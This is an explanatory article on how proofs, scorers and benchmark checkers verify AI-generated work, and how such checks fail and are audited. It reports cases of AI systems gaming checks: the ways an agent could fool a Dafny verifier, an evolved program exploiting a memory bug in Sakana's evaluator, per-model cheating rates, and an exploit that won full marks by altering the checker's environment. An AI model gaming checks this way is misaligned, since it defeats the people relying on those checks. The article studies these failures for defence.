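A proof may also rest on assumptions. Lean lets an author declare new axioms or write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem relies on. It lists only Lean's three standard axioms for all the main results of *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper whose Lean code Claude helped write.

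The command does not list conditions that are part of the theorem's own statement. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a geometry theorem that takes 16 results from the literature as hypotheses, or 17 in the two highest cases. Someone has to compare each hypothesis with the published result by hand, which the paper calls "tedious but manageable". If one of them is wrong, the kernel's check of the proof is still valid, but the theorem may not apply to the objects it was meant to describe.

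### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Lean's kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement expresses what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will reject any attempted proof.

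A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof succeeds. Suppose someone corrects the error by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but mistypes another condition so that n must be both at least 3 and less than 3. No such n exists, so the theorem is vacuously true and has a very short proof. Travel solvers had the same problem with translations that were too loose.

If a simple argument settles the formal version of a result that took a long paper to prove, the formal version probably differs from the original. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for auditing the statements and the definitions behind them for subtle errors. The suggested checks include testing definitions on special cases and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem.

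The amount of reading needed to check a formal statement varies enormously. The Fermat statement takes two lines, but the company Axiom's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on that list, and considers the successful proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence that no definition describes the wrong group, because that error would leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. It doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to admit extra groups, because the theorem would still be provable.

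Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, so the mistake would be the reader's if they assumed it did.

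OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how much the exact wording of the statement being proved matters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the argument into Lean and check it. The proof shows that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. This establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem, which both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Without a force, a fluid at rest would stay at rest. Whether a singularity can form in a moving fluid without an outside force is a separate question.

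### The Yang–Mills proof

In 1954, Yang and Mills wrote down the type of theory now named after them, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts. Physicists use a quantum version to describe the strong nuclear force. They had calculated with it successfully for decades, although nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in the four dimensions of space and time.

*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, sets out the official prize problem, which has two halves. One is to prove that the theory exists, by constructing it and showing it satisfies the standard requirements for a quantum field theory. The other is to prove that it has a mass gap, which means that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive energy. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first half for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the carriers of the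 force but no matter. The mass gap was still open in late November.

The Lean kernel checked that OpenAI's proof established its formal theorem. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross and including Jaffe, examined what the kernel could not check. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal version matched the informal treatment.

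On November 25 the committee reported that the comparison had been necessary. Douglas and colleagues wrote that, with a computer checking the proof's validity, the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

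An existence theorem can be too weak. For example, the claim that some quantum field theory exists in four dimensions has been known to be true for decades, because theories of particles that never interact satisfy it. OpenAI's theorem came much closer to its target, but a construction of something other than Yang–Mills theory might still have satisfied it, and the kernel would have been right to accept the proof. The written specification omitted part of what was required, though this construction happened to meet that part as well.

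The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that proof assistants do not check for. The committee had caused controversy by withholding the proof while it checked the material. It then released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew of.

### Program search with a scoring function

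In many problems, the goal is to find the best object of some kind, and code can score each attempt even when nobody can prove which is best. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs that construct such objects. The system gives the model a few of the highest-scoring programs so far and prompts it to write an improved version. It runs the new program, scores the output, stores the program if it works, and repeats, often about a million times. Several separate populations of programs keep the search from settling too early on one idea.

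The best-known result concerns cap sets. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 points with eight coordinates that are each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a selection of these points in which no three lie on a line, where lines wrap around so that 2 + 1 is 0. FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

Anybody can check this. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program goes through the 130,816 pairs and looks for the third point in the set. A simple scorer might look like this:

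```python
from itertools import combinations

def score(points):
    chosen = set(points)
    for a, b in combinations(points, 2):
        third = tuple((-x - y) % 3 for x, y in zip(a, b))
        if third in chosen:
            return 0              # three points on a line
    return len(chosen)
```

This scorer, written here as an illustration, never checks that the coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. A program could write every point with the digits 3, 4 and 5. The third point that the scorer calculates always has digits from 0 to 2, so it is never in the set, and all 6,561 points pass as a cap set. One more line that checks the coordinates fixes this. A person is unlikely to submit such an answer by accident, but a search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep it if any of a million programs produces it.

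AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same loop to whole programs and can work with several scores at once. It found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 7 × 7 = 49 needed when applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. Code can confirm the method exactly by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication.

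Searches of this kind have exploited real scorers. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that evolved code for graphics processors, with reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside readers tested some of the programs and found they were not nearly that fast. Sakana then acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a program avoid the correctness check. The company strengthened the evaluation to remove many such loopholes and revised its paper.

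Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, encountered a subtler difficulty when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Some conditions must hold at infinitely many points, and the search can exploit a scorer that tests only finitely many of them. If a function must never be negative, for example, the search may find one that dips below zero only between the tested points. Interval arithmetic prevents this by calculating guaranteed bounds on the function over whole intervals.

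### Software with a proof

The same methods can prove that a program is correct for every input. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and this Dafny program calculates the price of a hotel stay by repeated addition:

```dafny
method Total(nights: nat, price: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == nights * price
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < nights
    invariant i <= nights
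    invariant total == i * price
  {
    total := total + price;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The verifier breaks it into proof obligations, smaller claims that an automatic solver tries to prove. The verifier usually needs help with loops, so the `invariant` lines state what is true at the start of every pass. The second invariant holds at first because both sides are 0, and it continues to hold because each pass adds `price` to both. When the loop ends, `i` equals `nights`, so the total is correct for any stay at any price.

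An agent could satisfy the verifier dishonestly. It could weaken the specification to `total >= 0` and return 0. It could require `nights` to be 1, so that returning the price of one night is correct. Or it could insert a line that makes the verifier assume the total is right.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained Qwen models with a reward designed to prevent this. On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs, specifications and proofs, the model receives only the specification and writes the program and its proof over several turns, with access to the verifier. An audit reconstructs the specification from the submitted program and requires an exact match with the original. It also checks for assumptions and other constructs that let an obligation pass without proof.

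| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Passes the verifier with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

A partial proof's score is the weighted share of the obligations it meets. For example, a task might have two conditions on the result, a category with a weight of 1, and two safety conditions, such as staying within array bounds, a category with a weight of 0.5. A program that meets one result condition and both safety conditions scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67. The system counts the obligations before the model starts, so the model cannot raise its score by setting easier ones.

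On held-out DafnyBench tasks, the share of programs that passed rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a reward that only distinguished passing from failing, and otherwise identical settings, the share reached 71.0%. A second model, trained only to write proof annotations, repaired the first model's proofs; without it, the share was 88.7%.

Other tasks, called SWE-proof, were based on real software issues. The model wrote a small program representing the behaviour the project needs and proved that program correct. The share of held-out tasks with a complete proof rose from 56.3% to 100%. But when the agent also had to repair the project, its patches passed the project's withheld tests on 72.5% of issues, up from 59.6%. The proof covers only the small program, so it doesn't establish that the real patch behaves the same way.

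Other projects verify a translation of existing code and face a similar limit. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that convert cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks every proof, but an error in the conversion could leave a fault in the Rust program that the proof does not cover. De Moura reports a case where the Lean version is itself a working program. A general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, passed the library's test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

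A verifier can also guide the search before a program is finished. An earlier paper, *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024), had a model write programs in Dafny and in Coq, another proof assistant, one small piece at a time. The search abandoned any partial program that the verifier rejected, because no continuation could make it valid. With a budget of 5,000 tokens, the success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than when sampling whole programs and checking them at the end. Because the model also wrote the property to be proved, the researchers added a hidden second claim that followed only if the model had proved the right property.

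### What the successes can establish

A single verified example proves that something exists. The 512-point cap set is valid without a control group and regardless of how many searches failed before it. But to predict whether the same system will solve the next problem, a developer would need to know how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

AlphaEvolve's developers reported that, on more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. They chose the problems, all of which had to suit automatic scoring, so the figures are weak evidence about mathematics as a whole.

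OpenAI's October release has had too few retractions to support a comparison between papers with and without Lean code. Xena reports that three papers were retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. About 430 papers had no Lean code. At the same retraction rate, about two of the 290 papers with code would be retracted, and the chance of seeing none would be about 13%. Retractions also depend on which papers people have examined closely.

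Few of these studies test a method without a checker, partly because the method makes little sense without one. FunSearch, for example, could not choose among a million programs without scoring them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues varied when the verifier ran, and Ma and colleagues varied how its output became a reward, but both kept the verifier in every condition. The controlled puzzle experiments are therefore better evidence of how much a checker adds.

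Success on problems with a strong checker may also be a poor predictor of success on other work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One cause may be that a program that can score many answers, as in the systems above, allows both long searches and training on the results. Some of the gap may come from measurement, because progress is easier to demonstrate where code can score it. But the Yang–Mills proof involved both kinds of work, and the committee found faults only in the part that Lean could not check, where a theorem was too weak and credit for earlier research was missing.

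## Audits of the checkers

Most checkers are programs written for a particular task, and like other programs they contain mistakes. Researchers audit them by having people review the code or by running it on answers already known to be right or wrong. Audits of the most widely used coding benchmarks have found faults in a large share of the tasks.

### Tests written by developers

SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the project's adopted repair, called the reference patch, and tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. An agent reads the issue and writes its own patch without seeing the tests. The projects' developers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, so a different but equally good patch may fail them.

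OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. In one task, the issue was that a function ignored one of its settings, but the test required a warning with the exact wording the project had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see.

The 61.1% is probably too high. Three developers reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to flag it. If each reviewer wrongly objected to one good task in ten, the three would flag 27% of good tasks. OpenAI says the filter was probably too strict, but accepted this to be confident in the tasks it kept. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks in total, including those with other faults such as vague descriptions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

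Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, searched those 500 tasks for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches. They had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. They found 26 tasks with insufficient tests. In one task outside the 500, the issue required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data, but the original test only used data with gaps in both x and y, so it accepted a patch that failed when only x had gaps.

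Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for the 26 tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them, about 16%, were wrong. The true number of weak tasks may be higher, because this method finds a weakness only if some agent has submitted a wrong patch and GPT-4o writes a test that exposes it. Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in the code that reads the test results. When a test's name and result were on different lines of the log, the code could record the wrong name. Correcting such mistakes brought the number of wrong patches found to 169.

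OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that was not given in the issue. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that was not specified in the description. One such task described a single issue, but its tests came from a fix for three.

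The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark was faulty even after a review had discarded two-thirds of the original tasks.

A model that has seen the answer to a task can pass tests that are too strict for other solvers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Its reasoning on one task mentioned the software release that introduced a setting required by the tests but not by the issue description.

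OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed faults in 200 of them, while human engineers confirmed faults in 249. The engineers more often objected that tests covered too little. They chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

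### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Programs that grade mathematics usually compare the final answer with a stored one and ignore the reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions that such a program had accepted. The readers counted a solution as falsely accepted if it skipped an essential step, misused a rule, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but they could overlook slips that did not affect the answer. In one case, a model assumed three values of an unknown function and still reached the right answer.

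These false acceptances persisted no matter how many solutions the models sampled, and they were more common on harder problems. General-purpose Llama models produced more of them than Qwen models trained for mathematics. On a set of competition problems, even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion. They affected coverage most, probably because a model with many attempts is more likely to reach the right number by luck at least once.

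All the models are old, and none was trained to reason at length. GPT-4o did poorly at finding the flawed solutions, so using a model of that generation as a judge would not have solved the problem.

Whether the grading program made a mistake depends on the specification. If a user wants only the number, the program was right to accept it. But many developers train new models on the accepted solutions. For that use, the program should also check the argument, because a new model may learn bad arguments from solutions whose answers are correct.

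### Known answers and official checkers

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official checkers of six agent benchmarks by running them on answers of known quality. In most cases, the answer was a correct solution with a step removed or a value changed, which the checker should reject. On some benchmarks, the audit also used correct solutions with harmless changes, which the checker should accept.

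| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept an answer with a missing step or wrong value; on 24 others, the database comparison passes an agent that does nothing |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference patch with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
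| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 accept a defective output |

MCP-Atlas is the only one of the six that relies entirely on a model judge, which explains why its verdicts changed on identical input. The errors in the checking programs were mostly missing checks. For example, a checker in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals from a data-processing task but does not check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gave full marks to an answer that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

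Lenient checkers were much more common than strict ones in this audit. In Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the 158 suspected faults that survived a second review made the checker too lenient, and 29 made it too strict. OpenAI's audits of coding tests mostly found the reverse, and the choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI concentrated on tasks that models failed, where overly strict tests show up. Zhang and colleagues mostly tried damaged versions of solutions that the checker had accepted, which can only reveal leniency. To measure both error rates, a developer has to test the checker on both wrong answers and unfamiliar correct ones.

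### Checkers written by agents

Most real tasks come without a checker, but an agent can write one. The main experiment in *Veritas* measured how well agents do this. The agent receives the task and the starting files or database, and writes a program to judge other agents' work. It sees no correct solution, official tests or attempts at the task. The finished checker then receives the evidence the benchmark records. On τ²-bench this is the conversation and the database before and after it, and on Terminal-Bench it is the files left by the agent being judged.

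The researchers scored each checker against the official verdicts. Official checkers have faults too, so the researchers first certified the tasks and candidates. The official checker had to accept the reference solution and reject at least some other candidates. People examined every verdict that contradicted the intended one, and the researchers removed wrong candidates that the official checker had accepted. On τ²-bench and SWE-bench, the verdicts also had to stay the same over three runs, and the candidates had to be varied enough that deleting one of the official tests changed at least one verdict.

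The score is based on Cohen's κ (kappa), which measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose 40 of 100 candidates are correct, and a checker accepts 30 of the correct ones and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. It agrees with the labels on 80 candidates. A checker that accepted 40% of candidates at random would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of them, so κ is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A checker that rejected everything would agree on 60% of candidates but have a κ of 0.

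The study counts a missing verdict as a wrong one. If the checker in the example crashed on five correct and five wrong candidates that it would have judged properly, its score would fall from 0.58 to 0.38.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
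| TB-Science | 39 | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2, so the wide ranges in the third column come mostly from the software around it. On Terminal-Bench, many harnesses often failed to produce a working checker. The harness pi had the best agreement on the candidates it judged, 0.67, but it gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 candidates and scored 0.05 overall.

Veritas is OpenCode, an ordinary harness, with three additions. The prompt begins with a list of the evidence the checker will receive and a rule that recorded facts outrank anything said in the conversation. In one banking task, an agent had to log that it had verified the customer's identity. The checker from plain OpenCode accepted a run with no such record because the customer had mentioned a date of birth. The checker from Veritas looked for the record and rejected the run.

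Veritas also supplies a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, because tasks often leave out what company policy requires. Another test gave Claude Code the same additions. In one task, an airline customer with silver membership was entitled to one free bag on a basic-economy ticket. Plain Claude Code found no basic-economy booking with a bag in the database, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a checker that rejected the correct booking. With the library, it found a rule that linked the allowance to membership and set the number to one.

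The third addition is a set of nine principles for writing checks. Among other things, the agent should check results rather than methods, make sure doing nothing fails the check, use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and always deliver a file that loads.

Removing the principles lowered the score on τ²-bench from 0.79 to 0.25, below plain OpenCode's 0.56. With more evidence and rules but no advice on using them, the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct work. Removing the library lowered the score to 0.47, and removing the list of evidence lowered it to 0.73.

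Veritas's lead over the best ordinary harness is less certain than these gains over OpenCode. The lead was 0.03 to 0.08 on each benchmark, while two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.08. The researchers had developed the additions on the same τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks, though not on the two terminal benchmarks. The library's airline rules also came from other τ²-bench tasks, so the library suited that benchmark unusually well. When GPT-5.6-sol replaced GLM-5.2, OpenAI's Codex harness beat Veritas on SWE-bench Verified and both terminal benchmarks. GPT-5.6-sol delivered too few checkers on τ²-bench for a comparison.

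### Why the agents' checkers were too strict

On Terminal-Bench, checkers from Veritas rejected 97% of runs that did nothing and 89% of incomplete or damaged solutions, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of this low acceptance rate, since only 7 of the 189 candidates received no verdict.

Each condition in a checker is another chance to reject correct work. If each of six conditions passes 90% of correct solutions, and their errors are independent, a checker that requires all six accepts only about 53% of correct solutions. The checker rejects a wrong solution if it fails any one condition, and a run that has done nothing fails most of them.

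The agent also cannot discover that its checker is too strict. Before delivery, the harness runs the checker on something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files, and requests one rewrite if the checker accepts it. The harness cannot run the checker on a correct solution because none exists yet.

Some agents tried to solve the task themselves and used their own answer as the standard. One Terminal-Bench task is to find the positions in six proteins that have a certain unnamed feature. Checkers written with Qwen's and Google's own harnesses each required an exact match with a wrong answer, so they rejected the only correct candidate. Checkers from Veritas with the same two models tested little more than the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. They accepted the correct candidate, but they would also have accepted many wrong lists of positions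 with the same amino acid.

More attempts do not fix this kind of false rejection. The earlier formula assumes that a checker rejects correct answers independently at some rate, so that one eventually gets through. A checker whose expected answer is wrong rejects every correct answer, and an agent can pass only by making the same mistake.

### Learning checks from labelled answers

If a developer has answers marked right or wrong, an agent can use them to find where its checker errs. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, April 2026) describes a system that does this. A model writes several small sets of Python checks, and the system tests each set on the labelled answers. The system then picks a promising set and puts examples of wrong answers that passed and correct ones that failed into a second prompt, called the critic. The model uses the resulting diagnosis to write up to three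 revised sets. After 20 rounds, the system returns the best set, which contained one to six functions in every experiment.

The checks are ordinary code that a person can read, but the whole process is not purely deterministic, because a model may first extract values such as the final answer from the text.

The paper reports F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. The largest gain from revision was 55 points, from 30.1 to 85.1, for GPT-5.4's checks on ComplexFuncBench, a set of tasks that require several function calls. But the system had chosen those checks for their score on the same GPT-4.1 answers used to measure the gain. On answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they scored 49.7, the same as the first draft did on those answers. Other checks transferred much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks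 for IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, scored 81.5 on the original answers and 79.5 on the new ones.

The gains of up to 17 points in the paper's summary measure how much GPT-4.1 improved when it could call the learned checks as tools.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | With the learned checks |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.0% | 42.9% |
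| ComplexFuncBench | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| IFBench | 34.7% | 51.7% |

The 17-point gain was on IFBench, where a check can often directly identify the instruction the model missed. The other gains range from 1.6 to 6.6 points, and 6.6 points on AIME is four more problems out of 60. The model could ignore the checks, so these figures do not measure the effect of having the harness enforce them. The prompt also encouraged the model to check a draft before answering, which may have helped by itself. The system learned the checks from GPT-4.1's labelled answers on the same benchmarks, so gains on new tasks could be smaller.

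### Matching failures to remedies

The audits and the earlier experiments suggest six kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | A test tries gaps in both x and y, but never in x alone | Try the check on damaged versions of a correct answer |
| A rule is misread | The author takes a free-bag allowance to be zero | Give the author the policy itself |
| The check is too strict | A test requires a function name that nobody mentioned | Try the check on correct answers written in different ways |
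| The data are stale | The hotel has raised its price | Fetch the data again, and repeat the check when they change |
| Code cannot express the quality | A warning must be "prominent" | Ask a person or a model judge, and record the reasons |
| The agent games the check | The agent satisfies or tampers with the check instead of doing the task | Keep the check out of the agent's reach, and review accepted work |

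The strongest evidence is that audits can find rules missing from a checker. Extra tests exposed 92 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, and removing parts of correct patches exposed weak checks in a third of DeepSWE's tasks. Both methods need a correct answer to start from, and they find a missing rule only if a test or alteration happens to involve it. In the operating-room example, an audit would have found the missing rule only if a test schedule had used the shared scope in two rooms at once.

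Adding a rule can also create false rejections. Li, Petrovic and Park (2026), in *Bolo*, had agents write programs that run published AI models. Their first check was whether a program ran without an error, and 1,797 programs in two groups passed. A stricter check then tested whether each program loaded a model, applied it to the input and built its output from the result. It flagged 210, and a human expert found 138 of them faulty and 72 valid. Half of those 72 used software that the check did not cover. The expert also read 210 programs that the check had not flagged and found one faulty. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that a person or a model review each flagged program before the system excludes it.

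The main evidence on misread rules is the drop from 0.79 to 0.47 when Veritas ran without its library. This result comes from a single run on one benchmark, with rules from closely related tasks. A company that gave the agent its actual policy might get better results, since the agent in the baggage example still had to guess how a rule for economy tickets applied to basic economy.

Two results support the remedies for overly strict checks. The principles that tell agents to compare loosely had the largest effect in Veritas, although the experiment removed all nine at once. AutoPyVerifier revised its checks using examples of correct answers they had rejected, and this improved the scores in nearly every setting. A single correct answer would have exposed both faulty protein checkers. But one is not always enough. SWE-bench's tests all accept their reference patch, but many reject other valid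 repairs.

There is little evidence on stale data. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, describes a method for software projects in which the agent records the inputs behind each of its judgments. An ordinary program compares them with the current versions, and if one has changed, the agent must reconsider the judgment. By design, this catches a change in any recorded input, but it misses changes in inputs the agent forgot to record. The post reports experience from Matsakis's own projects but no measurements.

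Matsakis uses the same record for qualities that code cannot test, such as whether a warning is prominent. The agent judges the quality and writes down its reasons, and the program checks only that the record exists and that its inputs are accurate. Other agents can re-examine the reasons later. Under the more cautious instructions in Veritas, the author should leave such a requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test for it. In that case the harness should also tell the user that nobody has checked the requirement, or the requirement becomes an unenforced constraint.

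Agents sometimes game checks, and how often depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates measure cheating in scenarios that Gray Swan designed, so they do not show how often wrong work passes a check in normal use.

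Running a check where the agent cannot change it prevents tampering, but many checks still lack this protection. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that earned full marks on Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without completing any task. It worked because the benchmarks' checkers relied on an environment that the agent's work could alter. Isolation does not help if the agent exploits a missing rule, since the check then runs as written. To find those cases, a developer has to review accepted answers, and should do so again after switching models because a model that cheats more often can lower the precision ceiling.
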